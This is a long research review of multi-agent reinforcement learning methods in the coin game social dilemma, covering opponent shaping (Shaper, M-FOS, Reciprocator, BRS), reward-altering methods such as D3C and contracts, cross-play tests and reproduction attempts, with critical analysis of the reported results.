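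Shaper was trained with evolution strategies instead of a policy gradient. This method makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, lets each copy play, and moves the weights towards the copies with the highest total reward. It doesn't need to estimate how much each of the thousands of moves in a lifetime contributed to that total.

The trained shapers then played against new naive learners in 100 runs. The coin game scores are averages per episode, and the last column is their sum.

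| Player | Its score | Naive partner's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Fixed player from a trained naive pair | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The Good Shepherd, a shaper that other researchers published at about the same time as M-FOS, has no memory, so its policy stays the same throughout the partner's lifetime. It still got the highest score, which suggests that memory matters less in the coin game than in the games where Khan and colleagues measured its value. They consider this a weakness of the coin game as a test, a criticism that a later section discusses.

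The Good Shepherd and Shaper did best by the shapers' own objective, but each one's combined score with its partner was about 1.3, not much more than that of two naive learners. M-FOS with evolution strategies induced cooperation, and its combined score with its partner was 5.4. It had the same objective as Shaper, so it probably cooperated because it had failed to find the more profitable strategy of exploiting its partner.

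The result is nearly the reverse of the one in the original M-FOS paper, where the naive learner lost heavily. Khan and colleagues changed several things at once, including the training method, how far back M-FOS could look and what the players saw, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. With PPO, M-FOS did little better than a naive learner.

Khan and colleagues had found that a competent player could suppress a new learner's learning by reaching all the coins first, so they redrew the board so that each player always saw itself at the centre. New learners then came to collect roughly as many coins as a competent opponent. The fixed player in the table was already skilled when it met its partner, but it earned only 0.70, so a head start in skill cannot explain Shaper's 4.63.

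Shaper's moves also point to exploitation. At the start of an episode, before either player had collected a coin, Shaper's next coin matched its own colour only about 15% of the time. This rose to 25% if the partner had already taken a matching coin. Later in the partner's lifetime, the most common situation was that the partner had last taken a matching coin and Shaper a mismatched one. Shaper then took its own colour about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues interpret these matching coins as an occasional reward that keeps the partner from learning to defect.

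These rates are well below one half, so Shaper took its partner's coins more often than a player that ignores colour would. The average scores would fit an episode in which Shaper takes about one of its own coins and three or four of its partner's, while the partner takes three or four coins, all its own.

Extending the lifetime to 5,000 episodes did not help Shaper's partner, which averaged −4.84 while Shaper averaged 5.21. The partner of M-FOS with evolution strategies still averaged 2.27.

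The medians were less extreme than these averages, at 3.46 for Shaper and −1.73 for its partner. For M-FOS with evolution strategies, the medians were 3.19 and 3.28, so the partner did at least as well as the shaper. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.66 for Shaper's scores. That can't be right if the mean and median describe the same runs, because they differ by 1.17, and a mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation. The true variation between runs is probably much larger.

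Shaper does not exploit its partner in every game. Khan and colleagues also tested it in IPD in the Matrix, a larger grid game in which players gather cooperate and defect tokens and then meet to play a prisoner's dilemma with them. Shaper earned 22.44 there and its naive partner 21.49, while two naive learners earned 5.56 each. With the same objective, Shaper induced cooperation in one game and exploited its partner in the other, so a high score alone does not show which it did.

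### Reciprocator

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that M-FOS has to practise on partners that researchers can repeatedly reset. Outside the laboratory, a player would rarely get to start over with someone whose interests conflict with its own. Their player, Reciprocator, starts learning at the same time as its partner and influences that partner within a single training run. They make this possible by adding a reward for answering the partner's actions in kind.

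Suppose Red is a Reciprocator. Blue's influence on Red is the difference between the return Red can expect after Blue's actual move and the return it could expect on average, given how Blue usually plays. Red's influence on Blue has the same definition with the players exchanged. Red keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + Blue's influence on Red − Red's influence on Blue

Its extra reward at each step is

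old balance × Red's influence on Blue.

This is positive when Red helps a partner that has helped it, or harms one that has harmed it. Subtracting Red's own influence keeps Red from being rewarded repeatedly for responding to the same act.

For example, suppose each player takes a mismatched coin half the time when it has the chance, and that only the 2-point penalty counts as influence. Taking the coin then leaves the other player 1 point worse off than expected, and not taking it leaves the other player 1 point better off. Suppose also that Red is next to a blue coin. Each cell in the table shows Red's ordinary reward plus the extra reward.

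| Blue's previous choice | Red's balance | Red takes the blue coin | Red leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a red coin | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Left a red coin | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Red does better by taking the coin in the first case and leaving it in the second. In both cases, reciprocating brings the balance back to zero.

The balance resembles amTFT's debit, but it measures how the partner's moves affected Red rather than how much the partner gained. The extra reward resembles the added term in Advantage Alignment, which follows from an assumption about the partner, but Reciprocator's designers specified the extra reward directly.

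Reciprocator measures a partner's influence against that partner's usual behaviour, so a partner that has become predictable has almost no measured influence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produced a cycle. Reciprocator first learned something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner cooperated. Once the learner cooperated reliably, the extra reward faded and Reciprocator began to defect. The learner then defected more as well, which brought the extra reward back, and cooperation recovered.

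Zhou and colleagues ran the coin game eight times, in episodes of 32 steps. They give the penalty for a lost coin as 1 point in the text but 2 in a caption, and only 2 produces the zero average they report for players who ignore colour. When the naive learner played with Reciprocator, its own-colour rate rose well above its rate with M-FOS, and both players ended with positive rewards. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the numbers.

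Their results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma do include both sides' scores, calculated exactly. Reciprocator averaged −1.03 per round with a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. M-FOS averaged −0.65, and its naive partner averaged −1.88. M-FOS scored higher than Reciprocator, but only Reciprocator's partner came close to the −1 that each player gets under full cooperation.

Zhou and colleagues also counted coins and found that the naive learner collected far fewer with M-FOS than with any other partner. With Reciprocator, it kept collecting coins at a nearly optimal rate and changed only which colours it chose. They conclude that M-FOS uses its earlier training to reach the coins first, which suppresses its partner's learning rather than teaching it to cooperate.

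They used the original M-FOS program and settings, so their result is good evidence about the original one, and it favours the first row of invented counts over the second. The rising own-colour rate in the M-FOS paper is consistent with this, because a learner can have a high rate while collecting very few coins. But M-FOS does not inherently suppress its partner. Khan and colleagues' version, which used the redrawn board and evolution strategies, left its partner with a clearly positive score. Unlike M-FOS, Reciprocator has no head start over its partner, so earlier practice cannot explain its result.

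Two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins and earned about 8 points per 32 steps, not counting the extra reward. On a three-by-three board, that is 75% of the maximum if there is one coin at a time, but only 38% if there is always a coin of each colour. Zhou and colleagues mention two coins but don't state the size of the board or how soon a new coin appears. They compare the 8 points with about 2 for LOLA with opponent modelling, but that figure comes from the original LOLA experiments, which used a faulty version of the game.

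When both players receive the extra reward, they may no longer face a social dilemma. Zhou and colleagues reply that the reward favours reciprocity, not cooperation itself. That is true, since two Reciprocators would also earn it by harming each other in turn. But they are still rewarded for more than coins, so their cooperation is weaker evidence about self-interested learners than the experiment with the naive partner, which received only its own points.

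## Experiments that alter the players' rewards

The most direct way to stop two players from taking each other's coins is to change their rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this when they trained amTFT's cooperative policy on the sum of both scores. Players trained this way can reach the highest joint score in the game. Reaching it shows that they have learned well and that the new rewards favour cooperation. It doesn't show whether players rewarded only for their own points would learn to reciprocate, which was the aim of LOLA, or how the trained players would treat a partner whose rewards are unchanged.

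### D3C: players who share their points

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) start from the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses through self-interest. It is the players' total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost they could achieve together, so a value of 1 means that self-interest does no harm. This ratio is usually impossible to calculate for a whole game, so the researchers derived an upper bound that players can estimate while they learn. Roughly, the bound rises when a player's results are getting worse.

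To lower it, the players share their points. If Red and Blue each pass on a share s of what they score, Red trains on

(1 − s) · (Red's points) + s · (Blue's points).

Each player passes a share s of its reward to the other, including losses. When Blue takes a red coin, it keeps 1 − s of its own point and receives −2s from Red, for a total of 1 − 3s. Taking the coin therefore gives Blue a net loss once s exceeds one third. If Red would otherwise have collected the coin, Blue also gives up its share of Red's point, and the threshold falls to one quarter. The players can therefore remove the incentive to take each other's coins without sharing equally. At s = ½, each trains on the average of the two scores, which has the same effect as training on the sum. Sharing only redistributes points, so the pair's total remains comparable with totals from the original game.

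The players have to learn how much to share:

1. Each player starts out almost selfish, keeping 99% of its points.
2. It changes its share slightly in a random direction and trains with the new share for five to ten rounds.
3. If its return has fallen, it moves the share the opposite way. Otherwise it leaves the share alone.

Gemp and colleagues compare this to win-stay, lose-shift, except that the player reacts to whether its results are improving rather than to the results themselves. In the coin game, however, they added a constant of 100 to the measured fall in return, so practically every trial changed the share, whatever the outcome. These extra changes go in random directions and should cancel out over many trials, but in the short run they were probably much larger than the player's response to its returns.

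The experiment used a five-by-five board and episodes of 500 steps. Over ten training runs, the D3C players came close to the total return of players trained directly on the sum of both scores. Gemp and colleagues also plot one run in detail, in which the two players learned to cooperate, lapsed into taking each other's coins, and then recovered. During the lapse, both went back towards keeping their points for themselves. Similar swings occurred under various settings. An average over ten runs tends to hide such lapses because they happen at different times.

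Gemp and colleagues call the changes in sharing reciprocal. They correlated the changes in one player's sharing with those in the other's and got coefficients between 0.19 and 0.34, higher than expected by chance (p = 0.018). This is weak evidence of reciprocity, because both players' returns can suffer when either starts grabbing coins, and each may then adjust its share without responding to the other. The test also measures changes over training, so it can't show whether a player would retaliate during a game.

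The D3C paper does not test a constant defector in the coin game. Its proof covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player decides separately how to treat each of the others. In that game, D3C players end up with lower losses than defectors, by at least (k − 1)/k when there are k D3C players, because they cooperate with one another. With one D3C player and one defector, as there would be in the coin game, k = 1 and the D3C player has no advantage.

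How a D3C player fares against a defector in the coin game probably depends on whether it is still learning. If it is, and the defector shares none of its reward, the D3C player would train on a scaled-down copy of its own score and should learn to grab coins like any naive learner. If it has finished training with a cooperative partner, a defector could probably exploit it for as long as the player's policy stayed fixed. Sharing made mismatched coins unattractive during training, so the player had little reason to learn to retaliate.

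### The status-quo loss: imagining that nothing changes

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the points as they are and change the learner's objective. At every step, the player imagines that both players repeat their last moves κ times before the game continues, where κ is a random number from 1 to 10. If r is the reward it has just received and R the return from the rest of the actual game, the imagined return is

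(1 + γ + … + γ^(κ−1)) · r + γ^κ · R.

The player tries to raise a weighted sum of its ordinary return and this imagined return. The imagined return makes the player more likely to repeat a move if repeating it would have been good, and less likely if repeating it would have been bad.

With a discount factor of 0.96, ten imagined repetitions add up to about 8.4 times the last reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, these repetitions are worth about −25 to an exploited player, −17 to each player in mutual defection, −8 to each in mutual cooperation and 0 to an exploiter. The exploited player therefore switches to defection quickly, and the exploiter's advantage doesn't last. Badjatiya and colleagues argue that the players then spend most of their time either both cooperating or both defecting, and learn that cooperating is better. In 20 runs, their players averaged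 about −1.0 per round with hardly any variation, compared with −1.2 for LOLA and −2.0 for selfish learners.

This idea needs moves that are worth repeating, and a coin-game player who repeats "left" is not continuing to cooperate. Badjatiya and colleagues solved this with a procedure called GameDistill, which each player runs before training:

1. Two untrained players play at random, and the program saves the last few board positions before each reward.
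2. A network learns to predict both players' rewards and the colour of the coin from these positions.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the network's internal representations into two groups, which turn out to match cooperation and defection.
4. For each group, a further network, called an oracle, learns which moves to make.

When Red played alone, it took 8.4% of the blue coins following one oracle and 99.4% following the other. During training, the player only chooses which of the two oracles to follow at each step.

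On a three-by-three board, the resulting players had an own-colour rate close to 1, again with very little variation between runs. Selfish learners had a rate of one half, and LOLA players were well below the status-quo players. But much of this result depends on the oracles, because the coin game has no action labelled as cooperation and GameDistill supplies the labels. Badjatiya and colleagues describe only the status-quo players as using oracles, so part of those players' lead over LOLA may come from having an easier choice. The paper also gives the average reward of two selfish players as −0.5, although its point values imply zero.

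Badjatiya and colleagues trained a status-quo player against a partner that always defects, and it learned to defect too. It also learned to defect against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers present both results as strengths, since the player avoids being exploited and exploits its partner when it can. The second result also suggests that two status-quo players don't cooperate out of a general preference for cooperation. Their cooperation probably depends on how the partner reacts, either during the game or through further learning.

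In both tests, the player had a whole training run to adapt to its partner. Badjatiya and colleagues report no test of how a player that had already learned to cooperate with a copy of itself would act when it first met a defector.

### Contracts: a third party that pays for cooperation

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds a third party, the principal, which recommends a move to each player at each step and gives extra reward to those who follow the recommendation. It can't take reward away. Its main aim is to raise the players' total score, and its secondary aim is to give out as little extra reward as possible.

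The paper explains the payments with a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. If the principal pays each player 1 when both cooperate, neither gains by switching to defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and learners might settle on it, so the principal also promises 2 to any player who cooperates alone.

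| Player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 2 |

With these payments, cooperating is as good as defecting, whatever the partner does. If both players cooperate, the principal doesn't have to make the payment it promised to a lone cooperator. But because cooperating is no better than defecting, a principal that slightly underestimates what a player could gain by defecting will lose that player's cooperation.

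In the coin game, the right payment depends on everything the partner might do later, which is too much to calculate. To simplify the problem, the researchers assumed that each player either follows all of the principal's recommendations or ignores them all, and they trained the principal on random combinations of the two. They then fixed the principal's policy and trained new players from scratch, each learning independently, to test whether the contracts worked on players the principal had not trained with.

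This version of the game had a weaker conflict of interest than the original. Collecting a mismatched coin earned 0.2 points and took nothing from the partner, so it raised the pair's total by 0.2 instead of lowering it by 1. Two players who ignore colour therefore average 0.6 points per coin instead of zero. Where a new coin appears only after a pickup, they also collect coins faster than two cooperators, which further narrows the difference in score. Selfish players still did worse than players trained on the total score, so some conflict remained, but the result does not show how much the rewards would have to change to produce cooperation in the original game.

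On a seven-by-seven board with 50-step episodes, the new players nearly matched the total score of players trained to maximise it. They followed 80% to 90% of the recommendations, and the principal paid out just over 30% of their total score. The players did much worse when the researchers spent the same amount on a simpler scheme that paid them a fixed proportion of the total score. That scheme overpays in some situations and underpays in others.

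The contracts worked less well on a three-by-three board with 20-step episodes. The principal again estimated that payments of about 30% of the total score would be enough, but the new players fell short of the best total and did no better than under the simpler scheme. They had found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations. Raising the payments by a further 10% of the total score, to roughly 40%, solved the problem.

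To check whether players had a reason to ignore the principal, the researchers fixed one player's policy and compared the other's return from its own learned policy with its return from following every recommendation. On the larger board, the two returns were about equal, whether the fixed player followed the recommendations or used its own learned policy. The researchers did not test a scripted defector that takes every coin. If the contracts work as intended, a player facing this defector would still leave its partner's coins alone, because the principal would make that worthwhile. The principal would compensate the player for cooperating, but the player would not resist the defector as a reciprocator does, so the defector would keep the coins.

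### Whether changing the rewards solves the dilemma

Zhao and colleagues reject unconditional cooperation as a goal, so they excluded methods that change the learning objective in ways that could lead to it. One example they cite is giving players a dislike of unequal rewards. They do not mention D3C, the status-quo loss or contracts. Their objection fits D3C well, since two players who share rewards equally can learn to cooperate unconditionally, but it fits the status-quo loss poorly, because the player trained with it learned to defect against a defector. With contracts, cooperating unconditionally is no longer a mistake for the player, at least while the payments last.

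Gemp and colleagues defend changing the rewards with an example of which they write, "The fault lies in the game, not the learning." Each of two players chooses a number between 0 and 1. A player's loss is the square of its own number plus 1/(y² + 0.1), where y is the partner's number. Choosing 0 is best whatever the partner does, so both players choose 0 and each has a loss of 10. If both had chosen about 0.95, each would have had a loss of 1.9. LOLA can't help because one player's choice doesn't affect the direction in which the other learns. Sharing losses can help because each player then bears part of the harm it does.

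The example is sound, but its players choose only once and can't respond to each other. The coin game is interesting because a player with a memory can respond. Under the original points, a patient player already has a reason to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner, so the difficulty in the coin game lies at least partly in the learning.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes a better argument for this case. Independent learners have no particular reason to settle on the cooperative equilibrium when there are other equilibria, so anyone able to pay them should make cooperation worthwhile whatever the partner does. Deterrence is then unnecessary and may even do harm, as amTFT's false alarms probably did. The paper also criticizes methods that simply rewrite the players' rewards, because they assume control over everyone's training and ignore the cost of the intervention.

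The disagreement is therefore largely about who controls the rewards. An organisation that trains both players, or runs the platform they meet on, can use contracts or sharing and has little need for retaliation. A designer who controls only one player can't change the partner's rewards, and a partner that takes every coin will keep doing so unless the player can respond in a way that lowers the partner's total reward. Contracts also need someone to fund them, which took almost a third of the players' earnings on the seven-by-seven board, whereas two players who reciprocate need no subsidy.

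## Tests against unfamiliar partners and attempts to reproduce results

Most of the players described so far were tested against copies of themselves or the kind of partner they had trained with. Neither test rules out that they learned a convention that fails with other partners. Some researchers therefore use cross-play, testing a method against partners produced by other methods or other training runs. In IPD in the Matrix, for example, Khan and colleagues found that two Shapers earned 16.48 each and two M-FOS players 16.25. When Shaper met M-FOS, they earned 7.32 and 5.08, an average not much better than the 5.56 that two naive learners earn.

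### Scripted partners in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of more than 50 games with over 250 test scenarios. One of the games, Coins, is a version of the coin game in which each player sees only an image of its surroundings. Researchers can train agents in the game for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the scripted partners until the test, when they have to adapt without further training. An agent's score is its own return.

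| Partner | What it does | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Takes only its own colour | Defect |
| Defector | Takes every coin | Defect |
| One of the two above | Never changes its behaviour | Defect |
| Harsh reciprocator | Defects for 100 steps after one mismatched coin | Cooperate |
| Generous reciprocator | Defects for 150 steps after three mismatched coins within 150 steps | Cooperate |
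| Harsh strong reciprocator | After one mismatched coin, is spiteful for 50 steps, then defects for 50 | Cooperate |
| Generous strong reciprocator | After three mismatched coins within 150 steps, is spiteful for 75 steps, then defects for 75 | Cooperate |

A spiteful partner goes for the agent's coins first, even at a cost to itself.

The harsh reciprocator punishes a mismatched coin with 100 steps of defection. Two defectors average zero, so the agent loses roughly what it would have earned by cooperating for those steps. This loss outweighs the 1 point from the mismatched coin if a cooperator collects more than one coin in that time. Against the generous partners, an agent that could keep count would do slightly better than a cooperator by taking two mismatched coins in every 150 steps, because only the third brings punishment.

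No fixed rule about which colour of coin to take does well in all seven scenarios. An agent has to work out what kind of partner it has, and the only way to tell a cooperator from a reciprocator is to take a mismatched coin and see how the partner responds. The scoring also rewards an agent for exploiting a partner that always cooperates, so an agent like amTFT, which leaves a cooperator's coins alone, would lose points. A high average would therefore show that an agent adapts to its partner, but not that it is cooperative.

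Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three general-purpose learning algorithms, for a billion steps each, and also tried variants that shared rewards. They watched the trained agents play Coins and saw that none had learned to cooperate. This apparently includes the variants with shared rewards, which is surprising because Lerer and Peysakhovich's players learned to cooperate when trained on the sum of both scores. The restricted view may have made the game harder, and the researchers did not tune the algorithms carefully for each game.

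The published scores nevertheless look good. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, the worst agent moves at random. It collects few coins while its partner takes many coins of the random agent's colour, so its score is a large negative number. Suppose it scores −100 and the best agent scores 20. An agent that defects throughout and scores 0 then gets a rescaled score of 100/120, or 0.83. The researchers point out this distortion, but a reader who sees only the rescaled scores would miss it.

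None of these agents used a method designed for social dilemmas, such as LOLA or POLA. The result shows that ordinary learners don't pick up reciprocity in this harder version of the game either.

### Best Response Shaping and the tree-search test

A Melting Pot score depends on how well an agent responds to a given partner. Researchers can also test the reverse by fixing the agent's policy and searching for the partner's best response to it. The agent's reciprocity works if a partner that can predict the agent's every reaction still earns the most by cooperating. If that partner earns more by taking some mismatched coins, it can exploit the agent, even if the agent does well with copies of itself.

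Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, used this idea for both training and testing. Their concern was that LOLA and POLA players anticipate only one or a few of the partner's learning steps, so a partner that goes on learning for longer might find a way to exploit them. Their own method, BRS, trains a player against a network called the detective, which approximates the best response to whatever policy it meets:

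1. Before each move, the detective receives information about the player it is facing. For each move it could make, the program simulates short games in which the detective makes that move and then moves at random, while the player follows its real policy. The detective's average returns from these games become part of its input.
2. The detective trains to raise its own return against the current player and slightly altered copies of earlier ones.
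3. The player trains to raise its return against the detective. Its update makes moves more likely if they led to a good return, as usual. It also changes the player's policy in ways that make the detective's helpful moves more likely.
4. The player also trains against a copy of itself, with one set of weights controlling both sides.

The third step is possible because the program can differentiate through the detective's choices, which depend on the player's policy. LOQA later got a similar effect with less computation by assuming that the partner chooses actions based on its action values.

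Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game the fourth step is equivalent to training on the sum of both players' rewards, which the previous section counted as changing the game. When they left this step out, the player learned something close to extortion, getting much more cooperation from a best responder than it gave. It also exploited unconditional cooperators and did not cooperate with itself. Training against a best responder therefore taught the player to deter its partner, but the player became cooperative only when the shared reward was included.

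For the test, the researchers replaced the detective with a tree search. Before each move, this opponent plays out several continuations of the game against the player's actual policy, then chooses the move with the highest expected return. They tested three BRS players and six POLA players on the one-coin, three-by-three board. They had trained the POLA players with Zhao and colleagues' published program. Scores are in points per step.

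| Player | With itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.34 | −0.31 |

The tree search always cooperated with BRS players, but against POLA players it earned more by defecting some of the time than an unconditional cooperator would have. POLA players did better than BRS players against a constant defector, the partner that Zhao and colleagues had used to show that their players reciprocate. A player can pass that test and still be exploitable, because a partner that always defects is easier to recognise than one that defects selectively.

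The POLA average also obscures the difference between two kinds of player. Four of the six cooperated with themselves, but the tree search and other POLA players exploited them. The other two exploited unconditional cooperators and other POLA players, and could not cooperate with themselves. Full cooperation was not the tree search's best response to any of the six. Someone who trained only one POLA player could have judged the method by either kind.

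Aghajohari and colleagues also counted how BRS and POLA players reacted to each other. The table gives the probability that each one cooperated next.

| Situation | BRS | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Partner has just cooperated | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Partner has just defected | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Player cooperated but partner defected | 0.16 | 0.69 |

They interpret the 0.69 as a sign that POLA retaliates weakly, but it rests on only 72 cases, compared with 950 for BRS. In many of the 72, the BRS player may have been punishing an earlier defection by POLA. A player ends a feud by cooperating after a deserved punishment, so the figure may not indicate a weakness. The evidence from the tree search is stronger because it doesn't depend on how one classifies the moves.

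That evidence is also stronger against POLA than in favour of BRS, because finding a profitable way to defect shows that a player is exploitable, while a better search might still find one where an earlier search failed. BRS also had the advantage of having trained for this kind of opponent.

### A tournament between shaping methods

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, a 2026 preprint by Lee, Wang and colleagues, is a rare attempt to test methods from different research groups against each other in the coin game. It is under review, and the researchers developed one of the methods, DUOS, themselves.

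DUOS is a learned learning rule. After each batch of games, a network uses the player's own experience to update the player's policy. The researchers train this network over many lifetimes so that its updates raise the player's total reward, then freeze it. Each new lifetime begins with a random policy, which the frozen network then updates.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule can directly raise or lower the player's probability of cooperating in each situation, and it learned to steer naive learners. By the end of a lifetime, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the learner ended up cooperating in 14% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy during the lifetime had produced the learner's cooperation.

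The coin game has too many situations for this, so Lee and colleagues gave the rule a simpler job. They sorted the steps of each episode into nine cases, according to whether each player's last coin was its own, the partner's, or none yet. For each case c, the rule chooses a multiplier α between −1 and 1, and the player's policy moves in the direction

Σ α(cₜ) · Aₜ · ∂ log π(aₜ)/∂θ,

where Aₜ is the advantage of the player's move at time t. If every multiplier is 1, this is the ordinary policy gradient. The multipliers that DUOS learned were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so in this game it was an ordinary selfish learner. The likely reason, as the researchers say, is the form of the rule. It can weaken or reverse what the player would have learned anyway, but it has no term for the effect of a move on the partner, which is what Advantage Alignment adds.

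The tournament used a three-by-three board that always held one red and one blue coin. A lifetime was 16 episodes of 16 steps, and the last step of each episode gave no reward. The naive learner and DUOS started from scratch and had 15 updates to learn, each using 512 parallel games. Shaper and M-FOS were trained beforehand. Excluding games against copies of themselves, the agents' average rewards per step were 0.334 for Shaper, 0.194 for M-FOS, 0.048 for DUOS, −0.289 for the naive learner and −0.559 for Reciprocator.

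The results look different when the two players' rewards are added together. The preprint lists the rewards separately, and the last column is calculated from these.

| Pairing | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper and M-FOS | 0.032 | −0.298 | −0.266 |
| Shaper and DUOS | 0.127 | −0.373 | −0.246 |
| Shaper and Reciprocator | 0.643 | −0.865 | −0.222 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 0.534 | −0.754 | −0.220 |
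| M-FOS and Reciprocator | 0.567 | −0.618 | −0.051 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.411 | −0.447 | −0.036 |
| DUOS and Reciprocator | 0.454 | −0.482 | −0.028 |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 0.097 | −0.119 | −0.022 |
| Naive learner and Reciprocator | 0.259 | −0.272 | −0.013 |
| DUOS and naive learner | 0.230 | −0.216 | 0.014 |

A negative sum means that the players took more mismatched coins than matching ones. This happened in nine of the ten pairings, and in the tenth the players took almost equal numbers of each, so no pair cooperated to any useful extent.

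The six pairings without Shaper all have sums close to zero, as the theory section predicts for two players who ignore colour, where the faster one gains what the slower one loses. DUOS's lead over the naive learner fits this pattern well. If both ignored colour, DUOS collected about 0.22 more coins per step. Since DUOS was an ordinary learner here, its lead came from learning to collect coins faster, not from shaping its opponent.

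By contrast, the sums for Shaper's pairings are well below zero, so at least one player in each took mismatched coins more often than a player who ignores colour would. Khan and colleagues had seen Shaper do this with naive learners, but the combined score in their experiment was still slightly positive.

The winner of the tournament thus left its pairs worse off than any other entrant did. Ranking agents by their own reward need not produce this result. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS came first despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, much as tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent it faced. DUOS could win because some of its partners cooperated, and mutual cooperation yields more reward than narrowly beating a defector. The coin game tournament had no cooperative partners, so its ranking favored exploitation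 and speed.

### Self-play and the cooperative maximum

Among the tournament entrants, DUOS had the highest score against copies of itself, which was rescaled to a perfect 1.000. Its actual reward was only 0.014 per step, so rescaling made near-total failure look like success, as it did in Melting Pot.

Two cooperators could each earn at most 9/13 of a point per step here, or about 0.69. This is slightly more than the two thirds calculated earlier for a board with a coin of each colour, because in this version a coin can also appear under its owner, who can stay put and collect it in one step. That lowers the average time to collect a coin from 1.5 steps to 13/9. DUOS's 0.014 is 2% of the maximum.

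After seeing this result, Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS only in self-play, giving each copy the average of their two returns as its reward. It earned 0.075 per step. A version of M-FOS that had also been trained against other M-FOS players earned 0.073. Both scores are about 11% of the maximum.

The short lifetimes explain part of the shortfall for DUOS, which starts each one with a random policy. Its reward stayed near zero for the first few episodes, then rose and passed M-FOS's after the tenth, so it would probably average more over a longer lifetime. Short lifetimes don't explain the shortfall for M-FOS, which was already trained and whose reward hardly changed over the lifetime. But it had trained on only about 900 lifetimes of self-play, compared with 243,200 for DUOS. A failed run also lowered its average. Two of the three pairs earned roughly 0.11 and 0.12 per step,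 while the third lost a little.

### The reproduction checks

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether their copies of the older methods matched the published results, and set nearly all the pass marks in advance. For M-FOS, the marks were 75% of the published scores. The table shows the coin game checks, with M-FOS scores summed over a lifetime of 240 rewarded steps.

| Method | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
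|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS with a naive learner | M-FOS at least 33.2 and learner at most −18.5, in two of three runs | 70.89 and −75.00 on average; two runs passed | Passed |
| M-FOS in self-play | At least 15.4 in two of three runs | 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42 | Failed |
| Reciprocator with a naive learner | Learner's own-colour rate at least 52% in three of four runs and 56% on average; at most 52% in control runs | 61.7% on average, with all four runs above 52%; controls 47.3% and 53.1% | Uninformative |
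| Shaper | None | All three runs finished | Not checked |

M-FOS exploited its partner far more heavily than its developers had reported. M-FOS and the naive learner scored a combined 19.64 in the original paper, but −4.11 in the new runs, which used the developers' program. The pass mark required the learner to lose points, so a version of M-FOS that benefited both players would have failed.

Results for M-FOS vary widely between teams. In Khan and colleagues' median run with the same type of learning algorithm, M-FOS earned 0.24 points per episode and its partner 0.82, so M-FOS hardly exploited its partner. Khan and colleagues had changed what the players saw, among other things, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that the behaviour of M-FOS in the coin game depends heavily on details of the set-up.

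The attempt to reproduce the self-play version of M-FOS narrowly failed. Of three runs, one passed and another missed by one point. The average across all three was 15.2, about three quarters of the published 20.56. This looks more like an unreliable method than a false published result.

The check on Reciprocator was inconclusive because one of the two control runs, in which a pair of naive learners played without a Reciprocator, also went above 52%. The learner's average rate was still higher with Reciprocator than in either control, so the check gives no reason to doubt Zhou and colleagues' result. Reciprocator's last place in the tournament gives little reason to doubt it either, because in the original experiments its effect appeared only after about 25 episodes, and the tournament's lifetimes ended after 16.

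In these checks, Shaper, the winner, was not compared with a published coin game score, although Khan and colleagues had reported one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reproduced version of Shaper scored slightly below the pass mark.

LOQA and Advantage Alignment were not included in the tournament because they failed in the prisoner's dilemma. LOQA learned the published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper, and in none with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Its developers had not released code for this experiment or published the payoffs they used, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method from LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. They report no attempt to reproduce either method's coin game results.

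Three runs are weak evidence of how often a method works. If LOQA succeeded in 60% of runs, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing at most one success in three runs. Six failures are harder to attribute to chance, since a method that worked 40% of the time would fail six times in a row only about 5% of the time. But this calculation applies only if the rebuilt program was faithful to the original, which is the main thing in doubt.

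The two failures are also not independent. Duque and colleagues proved that the two methods steer the partner in nearly the same way, and both ran on the same program here, so a single mistake could have spoiled both. The failures do show that the published papers and programs were not enough for a competent outside team to reproduce the results in a very simple game. That is a fair reason to trust the methods less until someone else succeeds, but it doesn't show that they fail in the coin game.

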